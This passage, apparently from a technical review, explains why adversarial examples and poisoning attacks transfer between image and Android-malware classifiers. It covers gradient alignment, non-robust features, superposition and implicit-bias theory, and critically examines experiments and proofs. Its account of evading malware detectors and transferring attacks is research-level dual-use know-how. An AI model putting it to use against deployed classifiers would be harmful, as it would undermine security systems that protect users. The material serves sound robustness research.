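The predictions are close for all five kinds of model. This suggests that regularization makes a better surrogate mainly by suppressing what the model learned from the quirks of its own sample. Different kinds of model seem to share most of the direction, but not all of it. For example, the same calculation predicts 0.64 for the strongly regularized SVM and ridge classifier, but the measured values were 0.50 and 0.49.

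An alignment of 0.14 suggests that SVMs trained on separate images tilt in different directions. This is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that weakly regularized SVMs tilt because they overfit.

### How closely alignment tracks transfer

Demontis and colleagues then compared alignment with transfer across the 100 pairings of the ten surrogates with the ten targets that have gradients. For each pair, they divided the target's error under the transferred attack by its error under a white-box attack at ε = 1. The Pearson correlation between this ratio and alignment was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

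They found an even higher correlation, 0.99, between alignment and the similarity of the perturbations computed on the two models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the ten models were linear. For a linear model, the best ℓ2 perturbation is a step along the gradient, so apart from the limits on pixel values, two linear models have similar perturbations exactly when their gradients are similar. The 0.91 correlation is a better test, though the 100 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they provide fewer than 100 independent observations.

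The formula describes losses, but an error occurs only when the loss rises enough to carry the input across the boundary, so the ratio of errors can differ from the ratio the formula gives. When the strongly regularized SVM was the surrogate for the weakly regularized one, the ratio of errors was 0.29 and the alignment was 0.32. For two strongly regularized logistic regressions, the ratio of errors was 0.25, although the alignment was 0.51. At large budgets, the ratio of errors stops depending on alignment. At ε = 5, the weakly regularized SVM misclassified every image made for the strongly regularized one, although their alignment was still 0.32.

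The random forests were an exception because they have no input gradient, so the formula can't apply to them. At ε = 1, they still misclassified between 43% and 54% of the altered digits, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel's brightness was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross many such thresholds, and if the forest then puts every image in the same class, it is wrong about half the time. Random noise might have caused similar errors, so these errors may be only weak evidence that the forests and the surrogates had anything in common.

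### Android apps

The second test used DREBIN, the collection of Android apps. The classifiers saw each app as a list of 5,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker altered 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each, but could not remove any because that could break the app. An app counted as evading a classifier if the classifier let it through when set to flag 0.5% of harmless apps by mistake.

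When the attacker added 30 features, the strongly regularized version was again the better surrogate for all five kinds of model, although the difference for neural networks was small (62% against 58%). With five added features, the correlation between alignment and the ratio of transferred to white-box evasion was 0.69, which is lower than for digits but still substantial.

The results for the ridge classifiers show most clearly that alignment depends on both the surrogate and the target, so a surrogate that works well on average can fail against a particular target. The strongly regularized SVM was one of the best surrogates on average, but its alignment with the weakly regularized ridge classifier was only 0.03. With ten added features, 11% of the apps made to evade the SVM also evaded this ridge classifier, barely more than the 8% of unaltered apps that did. The strongly regularized ridge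 classifier had an alignment of 0.51 with the same target, and 80% of the apps made to evade it also evaded the target.

The random forests resisted these attacks well. With 30 added features, between 2% and 15% of the apps evaded them, compared with 5% of unaltered apps. Adding a few features changes the predictions of only some of the trees.

### Faces, and attacks on the training data

Demontis and colleagues used the third dataset, photographs of six well-known people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, for poisoning rather than adversarial examples. In poisoning, the attacker inserts altered examples into the target's training set to make the trained model worse. They also ran poisoning attacks on the 8s and 9s. The same derivation applies to poisoning if the loss is the retrained target's loss on clean data.

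Gradient alignment predicted transfer much less well for poisoning attacks. Its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box error was only 0.31, both for the digits at 10% poisoning (the attacker's examples as a share of the training data) and for the faces at 20%. The simplest surrogates were also no longer the best. For digits, the best surrogate was usually about as strongly regularized as the target. For faces at 20% poisoning, weakly and strongly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly, which the researchers attributed to the small training sets of 300 photographs. The face results therefore neither support nor weaken the explanation of adversarial examples.

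### What the formula leaves open

Demontis and colleagues describe alignment as "only a relative measure" of transfer, because transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradients. With a cosine of 0.4, a transferred attack raises the loss about 40% as much as a white-box attack, but the cosine doesn't measure how many inputs the attack will fool. An attacker without access to the target also can't compute the cosine.

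*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) offers some evidence that gradient size affects transfer. In a test on the Adience face photographs, adversarial examples tended to transfer better when the target, a VGG-16 network, had larger gradients on them. But under the usual cross-entropy loss, a model's gradient tends to be larger on inputs it gets wrong. If the gradients were computed on the altered images, as the description suggests, their size may be partly a result of successful transfer rather than a cause.

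These experiments also did not test the formula on the kind of network for which transfer is most puzzling. The neural networks among the surrogates had at most a few hundred hidden units and were trained to distinguish only two classes. Demontis and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues as having observed aligned gradients between models that share adversarial examples, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular to each other.

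The formula can predict some transfer even between models with nearly perpendicular gradients, if the perturbation is large. At a cosine of 0.03, one of Liu and colleagues' single steps, with an RMS size of about 23.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, should raise the target's loss about as much as a white-box step of size 0.7. The smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet averaged about 1.7 on the same scale, but they had to produce a chosen label, which is harder than causing any error. The formula therefore predicts an effect of roughly the right order, but probably too weak to explain why the other networks misclassified most of the images, so curvature would have to account for the rest.

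Alignment at the clean input predicts transfer especially poorly for iterative attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the surrogate's and the target's gradients can become increasingly different after the first few steps. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026), the average alignment along the attack's path was more informative than alignment at the starting point, but it was still only weakly related to success on individual images. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also links similar gradients with transfer but finds that other factors seem to matter too.

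Even where the formula works well, the cosine is an input to it, so the formula can explain when an attack on one model will raise another model's loss, but not why the gradients of models trained on separate data align at all. The gradients of untrained networks are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the alignment must develop during training. It could come from patterns in the data that all the models learn to use, or from the training procedure itself.

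## The view that models rely on the same fragile features in the data

Networks trained separately on the same task learn from similar images, so their gradients may align because they learn the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image collections contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use anything that predicts the label. If separately trained networks learn many of the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that reverses them for one network will also reverse them for the others.

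On this view, an adversarial perturbation adds real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people can't see.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
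- It is robustly useful if the average of the smallest value of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is at least some γ > 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful and an attacker who perturbs every image can make this second average negative.

They also analyse a simple case in which each class follows a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same variances for both classes. If the inputs vary independently, the best classifier gives input i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is its standard deviation. The table applies this to two invented inputs, an animal's outline and a faint texture, and gives the attacker an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

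| Input | Mean for y = +1 | Standard deviation | Average y·f, clean | Average y·f, attacked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Texture | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 40 |

The texture predicts the label better than the outline does, but an attacker can reverse it. The texture also dominates the classifier's gradient, which is (1, 40), because a small change in texture is strong evidence about the label. An average image of class +1 has a score of 5, and moving its texture by 0.2 lowers the score to −3. A second classifier trained on other images from the same source would estimate slightly different means and variances, but its gradient would also point almost entirely along the texture, so the same perturbation would fool it.

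If models rely on the same fragile features, this would explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues found directions that two models share, and Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that these directions are fragile features that both models use.

### Removing the fragile features

If a network's fragility comes from its training data, changing the data should change how fragile the network is. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, then rebuilt each training image to contain mainly the features that this network used. They did so by altering an unrelated training image until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's second-to-last layer as the original. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. As a control, they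 repeated the process using the features of a network that had not been adversarially trained.

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, white-box attack (ℓ2 budget 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

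Ordinary training on the first set of rebuilt images produced a much more robust network, so ordinary training alone doesn't make networks fragile. But training on these images doesn't give as much robustness as adversarial training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy under a stronger attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 61.6% with adversarial training but only 2.0% with ordinary training on the rebuilt images. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

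### The relabelling experiment

The paper's best-known experiment instead leaves fragile features as the only ones that help predict the correct class. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one in the list. Under the fixed rule, every dog is assigned to "frog".
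3. Perturb the image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network classifies it as the chosen class.
4. Label the perturbed image as that class. To a person, the image now looks like a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on only these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on clean, correctly labelled images.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

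| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The networks did far better, although almost every training image looked mislabelled. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped it recognize a dog in an unperturbed image.

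The fixed rule makes the test harder because visible shapes now predict the wrong class. A network that learned from shapes would call a clean dog a frog. On CIFAR-10, the new network assigned 43.7% of clean images to the correct class and 16.2% to the class given by the fixed rule. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's answer, so they add little evidence for the new label, and the new network learned from the shapes instead.

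### Learning from the perturbations and being fooled by them

The relabelling experiment shows that a network can learn from another network's adversarial perturbations, but not that a network trained on ordinary images learns the same features. To test whether the two are related, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with ResNet-50. They then trained the same architectures on ordinary images and measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were fooled more often, in both untargeted and targeted attacks.

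The feature view predicts this result, but five architectures are a small sample. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on the first measure and badly on the second because it processes images similarly. The feature view also allows for failures of transfer, such as the XOR counterexample, in which two accurate models relied on different patterns.

### Faint shapes and copied networks

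A perturbation can also make a robust feature slightly stronger or weaker. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but every perturbation pushes it 0.1 towards the assigned class. A new network could learn from this weak correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on random-label images.

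The fixed rule largely answers this objection. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average product of the robust feature and the label starts at −1, and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A model that learned from the robust feature would still predict the wrong class, so that feature can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network only on unaltered, mislabelled images, and it still did well on the original test set. He argued that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. If so, the new network may simply be recovering the old one's behaviour from its predictions.

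Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment also works across architectures. They accepted that it copies features, but argued that copying useless features wouldn't help it classify clean images. In Wallace's experiment, for example, a moderately accurate model might label images with green backgrounds "frog", and a new network trained on those wrong labels could still learn the real association between green backgrounds and frogs.

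A third objection, raised by Goh (2019) in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, is that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust without containing any fragile pattern that predicts the label. Suppose we take a robust feature, such as an animal's outline, and add a meaningless term that a tiny perturbation can change a lot. The sum still correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point but replied that such features would fail the fixed-rule test. The attack would change only the meaningless term, so the new network would learn to associate the outline with the wrong class. The experiment is therefore better evidence for fragile, predictive patterns than the definition alone would suggest.

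### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn. He describes a network's gradient as the sum of a feature component, which reflects patterns in real images, and a random component particular to that network. An ordinary attack moves the image along both. To remove the feature component, he trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and changed each step of the attack to

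x′ₙ₊₁ = Π[x′ₙ − α(∇ₓJ_f(x′ₙ, y′) + average of ∇ₓJᵢ(x′ₙ, y))]

Here J_f is the loss of the network under attack, J₁ to J₁₀ are the losses of the other ten, y′ is the chosen wrong class, y is the correct one, and Π pulls the image back within the budget. The first term makes the attacked network more confident of the wrong class, and the second makes the other ten more confident of the correct one.

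Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The table gives his results for CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2. The last two columns are for the network trained on the relabelled images.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Correct class on clean images | Class given by the fixed rule |
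|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran concluded that ordinary attacks find features, but that there are also many adversarial examples that are only bugs in one network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took his result as support for their explanation of transfer, because networks trained on the examples that did not transfer learned nothing about clean images. His data also fitted the trend in their comparison of the five architectures. They used his result against Wallace as well, because Nakkiran's relabelled images matched the attacked network's answers just as well as ordinary ones did, but a new network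 trained on them did not recover the attacked network's behaviour.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of architectures, because Nakkiran changed the perturbations and kept the network design the same. But his attack probably adds features of the correct class as well as avoiding features of the wrong one, because it makes ten networks more confident of the correct class. The added features now carry the wrong label, which could explain some of the drop from 23.7% to 2.5%.

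His results for ordinary PGD also differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the fragile features. Whether the network favors fragile features therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack or the training.

The split into feature and random components may also help reconcile the feature view with the nearly perpendicular gradients of ImageNet networks. Liu and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.03 between two networks' gradients, which is what would result if each gradient had a cosine of 0.17 with a shared direction and the rest were unrelated. The networks could then share some fragile features even though most of each gradient was specific to that network.

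Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorized nearly all of the images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image. Overfitting can therefore produce adversarial examples on its own, although Nakkiran did not report whether these examples transfer.

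### Bugs at small budgets, features at larger ones

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks find bugs and how often they find features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' class probabilities. For each adversarial example, they calculated how far these averages moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

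score = distance between the clean and altered image / average distance between clean images of the two classes

A score near 1 means the other copies respond to the altered image as differently as they would to a real image of the wrong class. A score near 0 means only the attacked network's answer changed, so Crawford and colleagues call the example a bug.

On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful adversarial examples at small perturbation budgets were bugs. Above a certain budget, most exploited features. Bugs apparently need smaller perturbations than features, which is another reason the smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found rarely transferred.

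The score alone can't show that features cause transfer, because it counts an example as using features only if the example affects other copies of the network. Crawford and colleagues therefore also tested the examples after applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. A network trained this way should learn features that survive such changes. With a budget of 16/255, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the chosen wrong label. Only 4% of examples made by Nakkiran's method did, and the network gave 86% of them their correct label again. Unlike the transferring examples, the non-transferring ones seem to depend on precise pixel patterns.

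### Fragile parts of robust features

Fragile features might be artefacts of how people collected the images, or they might be small parts of recognizable objects. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as examples of the second kind, and call such features entangled with robust ones.

To test for entanglement, they trained networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, then tested the networks on images rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks, so that only robust features should predict the label. If fragile features were unrelated to robust ones, a network trained on images with random labels should do no better than chance, and one trained with a fixed relabelling rule should do worse than chance, because it would have learned to associate robust features with the wrong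 classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | ImageNet-9 (chance about 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Labels by a fixed rule | 11–14% | 22–24% |

The ranges cover four sets of test images, rebuilt from networks trained against perturbations with ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. All the results are above chance, though only slightly for the fixed rule on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-9 results, for photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, are better evidence.

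Entanglement could explain why transfer is often incomplete. If a dog's nose and fur each predict "dog", one network may rely on the nose and another on the fur. Both features are fragile, but a perturbation that disguises the nose won't fool the network that relies on the fur.

Springer and colleagues suggest that networks share more of their robust features than of their fragile ones, and they use this to explain why slightly robust networks make better surrogates. In their test, an ordinary network correctly classified 58% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 80% of those rebuilt from the features of a network trained against adversarial perturbations with a budget of 1/16. The comparison is not entirely fair, because images rebuilt from an ordinary network still look like the unrelated images they started from, and those visible shapes may mislead the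 network being tested.

### Features stored in overlapping directions

Two recent papers investigate whether fragility comes from how a network stores its features. In these papers, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with a few hundred units can have only a few hundred perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because few features are active at once in a normal image, so overlapping ones rarely interfere.

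If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

Interference is the sum of the contributions that other features make to one feature's reading. Suppose that one feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the directions of 50 others. An attacker who raises each of those 50 activations by 0.05 raises the reading of the first feature by 0.25 without changing that feature's own activation.

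Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks fragile, but did not test transfer. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally came with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They also suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

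Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did test it. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To turn class j into class k, the best small perturbation changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

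vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ)

Only dot products between directions appear here, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change them. Two networks will therefore have the same best perturbations if the angles between features are the same in both, even if the directions themselves differ.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how the inputs were correlated and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to be active in pairs, the arrangements were more similar, and 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the features at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

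Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, overlap between the class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions. Networks with different starting weights also arranged their class directions similarly. But the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class, and the two-dimensional networks classified only 59% of clean images correctly. They did not measure transfer between these networks, so their transfer results come only from the artificial task.

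The overlapping-features account is meant to complement the feature view, but the two differ on where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of patterns in the data, but in the artificial task, the network was fragile only when it had too few dimensions to keep the classes apart. The accounts are closer on transfer, because correlations in the data determine how networks arrange their features. However, the overlapping-features account adds that using the same features isn't enough for transfer. When the inputs were independent, the networks all learned the same task from the same kinds of evidence, yet their adversarial examples rarely transferred.

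## The view that training itself produces the shared directions

Many different networks can fit the same training images, and some of them would be hard to fool. Fragile features in the data explain what two networks might have in common, but not why both rely on them. One answer is that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, favours some solutions over others. Networks that start from different random weights would then become fragile in the same directions.

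### Linear classifiers that separate the same data

The max-margin classifier for a training set is the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest examples. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that the max-margin classifier's weight vector w* is an adversarial direction for every linear classifier that classifies the whole training set correctly. If an attacker moves an example of class −1 far enough along w*, or an example of class +1 far enough against it, every such classifier assigns the example to the other class.

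The proof uses the fact that w* always has the form

w* = a(p − q)

where a is a positive number, p is a weighted average of examples from class +1, and q is a weighted average of examples from class −1. A linear classifier that makes no errors gives a positive score to every example of class +1, and so also to their average p. In the same way, it gives q a negative score. Its score must therefore rise from q to p, and at the same rate everywhere along that direction.

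This argument holds however the classifiers were trained. It applies to the direction between any weighted averages of the two classes, not only the max-margin direction. One example is the shift between class averages that Tramèr and colleagues used on 3s and 7s.

The table compares three invented classifiers on a dataset of three two-dimensional points from Charles and colleagues. Classifier A has the score v, B has u + v + 0.5, and C has −u + v + 0.5.

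| Point (u, v) | Class | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A is the max-margin classifier, so w* points straight up. Moving (1, 1) down by slightly more than 2.5 fools all three classifiers. But an attacker who has only B would follow B's gradient and move the point along (−1, −1). C's score then stays at 0.5 however far the point moves, because the gradients of B and C are perpendicular. The theorem guarantees that a shared direction exists, but an attack on one classifier may not find it.

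The theorem also sets no useful limit on the size of the perturbation. Charles and colleagues claim that one length is enough for every classifier and every training example, but their proof supports this only for the example closest to each classifier's boundary. Suppose class +1 contains (0, 1) and (10, 5), and class −1 contains (0, −1). The direction w* still points straight up, and a classifier with the score u + 0.01v makes no errors. An attacker would have to move (10, 5) down by more than 1,005 to fool it.

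Training does affect whether pairs like B and C persist. With the logistic loss, gradient descent keeps turning a linear classifier towards the max-margin one even after the classifier has separated the data. B and C would both turn towards A, and their gradients would eventually align. This requires B and C to have the same training data, though. A weakly regularized linear SVM is roughly a max-margin classifier, and Demontis and colleagues measured an alignment of only 0.14 between such SVMs trained on separate images.

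For separate samples, Charles and colleagues proved a weaker result. Each of two linear classifiers learns independently from its own n examples, and must classify all but a fraction ρ of them correctly with a score of at least 1 in size. Let B be the greatest length of the weight vectors and R the greatest length of the inputs. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction fools both classifiers on at least

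(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, this is about 5,800 examples. Both classifiers generalize well enough to get most of the other's sample right, so the first theorem applies to the examples that both classify correctly.

Their extension to two-layer ReLU networks covers only networks that have no negative output weights and predict class +1 when the output passes a threshold. The inputs that such a network assigns to class −1 form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If one input in a convex region can move forever in some direction without leaving, so can every other. Moving from an example of class −1 to one of class +1 does leave the region, so moving far enough in that direction changes the network's prediction for every input it assigns to class −1. The theorem doesn't cover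 class +1, and ordinary networks have output weights of both signs.

The max-margin direction does not always fool these networks. The network printed in the paper's counterexample misclassifies two of its three points, but a simpler network gives a valid counterexample. Its output is ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), which equals |u|, and its threshold is 0.5. It classifies all three points in the table correctly, and (0, −1) stays in class −1 no matter how far an attacker moves it upwards.

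Charles and colleagues also trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 networks on random sets of 10,000 MNIST images. Adversarial examples computed on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, while those computed on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. Charles and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer more easily from complex models to simple ones. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates, the models used to compute the attacks, work better, but their weakly regularized linear SVMs were also poor surrogates.

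### Very wide networks

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights. But the wider the network, the less each weight has to change for the network to fit its training data. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights w₀ and a small learning rate, the output does become linear in the weights:

f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient here is taken over the weights, not over the input. The network behaves like a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇_w f(x; w₀), and training never changes these features. What it learns depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

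Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x; w₀)·∇_w f(x′; w₀)

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In the infinite limit, the kernel depends on the architecture but not on the random starting weights.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this limit to compute adversarial examples without training a network. When a network learns by minimizing squared error until it fits all the labels, its learned output is a weighted sum of the kernel values Θ(x, xᵢ) over the training images xᵢ. Suppose there are two training images, x₁ with label +1 and x₂ with label −1, and that the kernel is 2 between each image and itself and 1 between the two. The learned output is then

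f(x) = Θ(x, x₁) − Θ(x, x₂)

To fool the network on an image of class +1, the attacker makes the image less similar to x₁ and more similar to x₂, as measured by the kernel. In general, the one-step attack is x′ = x − yε·sign(∇ₓf(x)). This formula contains no trained weights, so the attack is the same for every very wide network with that architecture and training set.

They tested the attack on wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes. The kernel's gradients stayed strongly aligned with the networks' gradients throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as white-box attacks did, eventually to 0%.

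To get this result, the attacker needs the training data and the architecture. The trained network's output also includes its random starting output f(x; w₀), the part of the function that differs from one run to another. Tsilivis and Kempe often subtracted it before comparing a network with the kernel.

The kernel may also help explain transfer between architectures. Tsilivis and Kempe split the learned output into features, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values between training images. Gradient descent learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first, and these tended to be robust. Many of the later features were useful but fragile, and looked random to people. The first five features for a picture of a car looked fairly similar across seven architectures. This similarity may not explain transfer, however, because transfer depends mostly on fragile features and the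 first five are the most likely to be robust.

Practical networks often leave this regime because their kernels change during training. When Tsilivis and Kempe trained a deep convolutional network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, its kernel changed a lot early in training. The infinite-width argument therefore can't show that ordinary networks learn the same function.

### Two-layer networks that learn their own features

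Another set of proofs allows the features to change. These proofs concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and they build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. The theorem covers a class of ReLU networks that includes two-layer ones, trained with the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network classifies its training data well enough, the direction of its full list of weights θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

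minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

At a stationary point, no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement. For a linear classifier, the only stationary point is the max-margin classifier. A two-layer network can have many, so two training runs may end at different networks.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that under certain conditions a single perturbation fools all of them. The theorem applies to m training inputs in d dimensions, all of length √d, with at least a fixed share in each of the two classes. The inputs must also be few and nearly perpendicular:

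m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(M + 1))

where M is the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs. The perturbation is

z = η·(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ)

for some η > 0, and its length is at most proportional to √(d/m). Subtracting z from any training example of class +1, or adding it to any of class −1, reverses the network's answer. This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights from which training succeeds. When the classes are equally large, z points from the average of class −1 to the average of class +1.

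At a stationary point, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training inputs. If the unit's output weight is positive, examples of class +1 have positive coefficients in this sum and examples of class −1 have negative ones. If the output weight is negative, the signs are reversed. Because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, adding z raises the input to every unit with a positive output weight and lowers the input to every unit with a negative one. Two networks can therefore have quite different hidden units and still respond to z in the same way.

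A network can fit the same data without this weakness. Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network with one hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. With d = 10,000 input dimensions and perpendicular inputs of length 100, fooling this network takes a perturbation longer than 25. If the number of training examples m grows in proportion to d, a perturbation of bounded length is enough to fool the trained networks, however large d is. A large margin in the space of weights doesn't guarantee a large distance between an input and the decision boundary.

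The theorem covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to new inputs. It assumes that the data form k clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The training set can range from slightly larger than the number of clusters to much larger than d. With high probability, gradient flow then leads to a two-layer network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation much shorter than √d reverses its answers. The perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so it also fools networks trained on separate samples. A robust network exists here too, but training fails to find it.

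These results give the clearest mathematical case for the view, because the data determine the shared direction and training makes the networks fragile along it. But their conditions are far from those of real image collections. In the theorem by Vardi and colleagues, two training inputs with a cosine of 0.5 at MNIST's 784 dimensions bring the limit on m below one image. The condition that Frei and colleagues place on the clusters is

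k(M + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10

where M is now the largest absolute dot product between two centres, and σ is the standard deviation of each input value within a cluster. For a 224 × 224 colour image and exactly perpendicular centres, this allows at most eight clusters when σ = 0.1 and none when σ = 1. Photographs of a single ImageNet class vary far more than a cluster with σ = 0.1.

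The effect may also occur outside the conditions covered by the proofs. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the same small perturbation changed the answers on almost all training examples even when there were many more examples than dimensions, and making the network wider didn't change the size of perturbation needed. But these experiments used two-layer networks. In the deep ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues measured, the input gradients of different models were nearly perpendicular, which makes one dominant shared direction unlikely.

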